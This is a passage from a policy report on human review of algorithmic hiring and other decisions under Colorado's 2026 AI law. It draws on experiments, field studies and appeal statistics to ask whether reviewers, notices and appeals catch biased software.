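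Accounts differ on whether the law itself is to blame. Wright and colleagues wrote that it gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely tries it. If Timko and Schmidt are right, the city could fix much of this without new legislation.

New York City has not rewritten its law so far in 2026, but the City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a report on how these tools affect employees. Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use in employment decisions since 1 January and also prohibits its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Illinois law could eventually provide a closer comparison for Colorado's notices, but it is less than a year old.

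### Do people correct biased software?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this at the University of Washington with 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

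Each participant did this four times, once without advice and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI. One set of recommendations was neutral. Another was moderately biased, at rates based on tests of real language models, and the third was severely biased, recommending candidates from only one group.

Without advice or with neutral advice, participants favored neither group. With moderately biased advice, their choices showed no statistically significant difference from the software's. With severely biased advice, they favored the recommended group up to 90 percent of the time. Some participants who called the advice poor still shifted their choices toward it.

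The study's design made the advice easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the software break the tie, and most had little or no hiring experience. A recruiter who knows the job and has time to read might do better. But close calls are common in real hiring, and a biased tool that decides them can do a lot of damage.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports one hopeful result, a 13 percent drop in bias when participants began with an implicit association test, which measures unconscious stereotypes. In the paper, the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons behind it was, so the evidence is too weak for an employer to count on a short test to fix its review process.

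Gaudeul, Arrigoni and other European Commission researchers ran a similar experiment with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that used both. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic had counted.

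Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary that participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. They took the advice in 55 percent of cases, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance with two applicants. They therefore overrode the software often, but not specifically when it discriminated. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

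### Evidence from real decisions

Studies of real institutions are more encouraging. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective US university that showed admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two similarly accurate models and, for each of 19,545 applications, randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models disagreed on 73 percent of the applicants.

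Applicants who happened to get the higher score were only 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference would have been much larger if officers simply followed the score. The margin of error still allows for an increase of about one point, which would matter when only about 4 percent of these applicants got in. The experiment also couldn't detect a bias shared by both models. Such a bias is plausible because both were trained on the same university's past decisions.

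Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analyzed 58,765 candidate searches by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They found that recruiters' own lists were fairer to both sexes than the software's, and that the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then searched for more people themselves. But the recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so easier searches may have been concentrated in one group. The database also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which many employers don't do.

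Human discretion can reduce or increase racial disparities. Lee and colleagues describe a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between Black and white children, but the workers' judgment narrowed it to 9 percent. In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended bail terms more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

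Agreement with a tool's recommendation doesn't prove that the tool changed the decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges who saw a pretrial risk score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Yet in a randomized trial that Lee and colleagues describe, giving judges this score had little overall effect on their decisions. This finding supports the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to Colorado's draft presumption, but it doesn't remove the reason for making the company produce the evidence.

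### What "meaningful" review would take

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers who ran the Washington experiment, argues that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short. The field studies suggest, more narrowly, that review can work when experienced people have time, information the software lacks and real freedom to disagree. The admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters, and the university didn't use the score to reject anyone automatically.

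Colorado's standard for human review includes some of these conditions, since it requires reviewers to have training, authority and access to the evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends training reviewers on cases where the software is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers when the employer measures their speed. Colorado's standard doesn't address workload, so an employer could give a well-trained reviewer forty files an hour.

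The main problem with bias, however, is that even better reviewers may not be able to detect it in a single decision. In the Washington experiment, each choice was defensible because the candidates were equally qualified. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices. A conscientious reviewer who reopened one rejected candidate's file would find that the three people chosen were also qualified, and could reasonably uphold the decision.

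The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases. Colorado's 2026 Act doesn't require either.

None of these experiments tested Colorado's exact procedure, in which a person reviews a rejection at the applicant's request. The request might make the reviewer look more carefully, but the reviewer also knows the original result and may have to tell a colleague that it was wrong.

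### Who uses notices, explanations and appeals

Few people in Wright and colleagues' study found New York's notices. Students often gave up after searching for 30 minutes and clicking through an average of 17 pages. Only three of the notices they found listed the types of data the tool used. None of the audit reports contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers must tell applicants in the notice that they can request an alternative process, but they don't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

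Colorado's first notice could also go unnoticed, since a link near the application form is enough. The explanation should reach more people because the company has to send it to the person after an adverse outcome, but they may not be able to use it. The professionals in the European experiment saw how much gender had counted and still followed the discriminatory model. A rejected applicant has more reason to object but sees only their own result.

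Health insurance provides some of the best figures on appeals. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied in-network claims in HealthCare.gov plans in 2023. Insurers upheld 56 percent of the appealed denials. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for prior approval that year, and insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 percent of the appealed denials.

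An appeal can be very valuable to those who make one, but most people don't. The success rates wouldn't hold for everyone, because some denials are clerical or not worth fighting, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, some of the people who didn't appeal would probably have won.

These figures also suggest that employers are unlikely to face review requests from every rejected applicant, which could overwhelm them. In the earlier example, reviewing all 4,990 rejections would take more than 800 hours. If applicants asked for reviews at the Medicare Advantage rate, the work would take about 100 hours, and at the HealthCare.gov rate about eight. Job applicants may behave differently, especially if asking takes one click.

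The evidence on correcting data is also mixed. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five got an error corrected after disputing it, and about one in twenty moved into a better credit risk category. The right to correct data can change outcomes, but these people had help that a rejected tenant usually lacks. US credit law and the GDPR generally don't require companies to publish how many people ask for reasons or human review, so there is no comparable rate for those rights.

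### Which problems Colorado could repeat

New York's problems have different causes, and Colorado's 2026 Act shares only some of them:

| Problem | Main cause | Under Colorado's 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide that their tools aren't covered | Narrow scope | The statute is broader, but the company still makes the first judgment |
| Employers withhold bad audit results | A duty to publish evidence that plaintiffs can use | No duty to test or publish |
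| Applicants can't find or understand notices | Type of duty, made worse by vague rules | Likely for the first notice, less so for the explanation |
| Complaints don't reach the regulator | Weak enforcement | Depends on the attorney general's office, which has little money for this |
| A reviewer can't see a pattern in one file | Type of duty | The same |

New York's experience is weak evidence against the yearly reviews in Colorado's 2024 Act. Those reviews would have been internal, so employers would have had less reason to hide them, though a plaintiff might still have obtained them in a lawsuit. They would also have covered tools that New York's definition leaves out. But employers would have reviewed themselves without supervision, and there is little reason to expect those reviews to be better than the independent auditors' reports, in which the Comptroller found many problems.

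This research cannot show whether either Colorado law would reduce discrimination. None of the studies compares hiring outcomes before and after a legal duty began. Most of the evidence concerns hiring, while Colorado also covers housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. The attorney general must report the number of enforcement actions and cure periods under the 2026 Act. The state will have trouble finding out whether its approach works unless it also collects figures on how many people ask for human review and how many decisions change.
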